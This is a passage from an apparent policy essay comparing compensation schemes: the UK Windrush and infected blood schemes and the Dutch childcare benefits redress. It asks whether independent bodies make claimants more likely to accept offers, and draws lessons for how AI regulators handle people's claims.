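The higher minimum payment is the nearest thing to a test of whether low offers were the main obstacle. If they had been, applications should have jumped towards the estimate, as they did in the Netherlands. They did not, which points towards proof, information and fear as obstacles but doesn't show how much each mattered. Moving the scheme to another body would have addressed fear directly, but it would have helped with proof only if the new body had also required less of it.

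Applicants who thought their award too low could ask the Home Office to review it, and then go to the Adjudicator's Office, an outside reviewer that could recommend but not order the Home Office to change its decision. In 2025 the government appointed an independent Windrush Commissioner, Clive Foster, to speak up for victims, but the Home Office kept the power to decide claims.

### Whether an independent body raises acceptance

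No case gives a clear answer, partly because "independent" covers such different arrangements. The Dutch committee consisted of outside experts, and parents still objected to more than half of the decisions that followed its advice. Another outside panel, the Commissie van Wijzen, reviews cases in which the Dutch recovery agency plans to refuse compensation. In 2025 it disagreed with the agency in just over 3% of them. The panel may have found the agency nearly always right, but a parent who already distrusted the agency could take the same figure as proof that the panel approved whatever the agency decided. Parents went in large numbers to an organisation that they could speak to without dealing with the ministry, even though the ministry signed the settlement.

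Independence doesn't guarantee speed either. In 2024 the UK set up the Infected Blood Compensation Authority, at arm's length from ministers, to pay people whom the National Health Service had infected with HIV and hepatitis through contaminated blood. In July 2025 the judge who had led the public inquiry into the scandal said that delays and poor decisions about compensation were harming victims further. The Dutch foundation was also slow, because it attracted more people than it could serve.

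The Dutch experience suggests that AI regulators should separate the person who listens to a claimant from the office that pays. Ruth suspects the ICO of siding with business, so she would learn little from its opinion of her £200 offer. If a charity or her union had first written down what she lost because of the rejection, and she could see how the company arrived at the sum, she would have some basis for judging the offer without relying on the ICO. She might still refuse it as too small.

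The Dutch routes could provide a proper test of acceptance. The foundation has queues in only some regions, probably for reasons, such as a shortage of local volunteers, that have little to do with how much parents there trust the state. Long queues should push some parents who would otherwise have chosen the foundation towards the ministry's route. If the ministry published the size of the offers and how many parents signed in each region, researchers could check whether similar parents turn down similar sums more often when the money comes from the office that once accused them of fraud.
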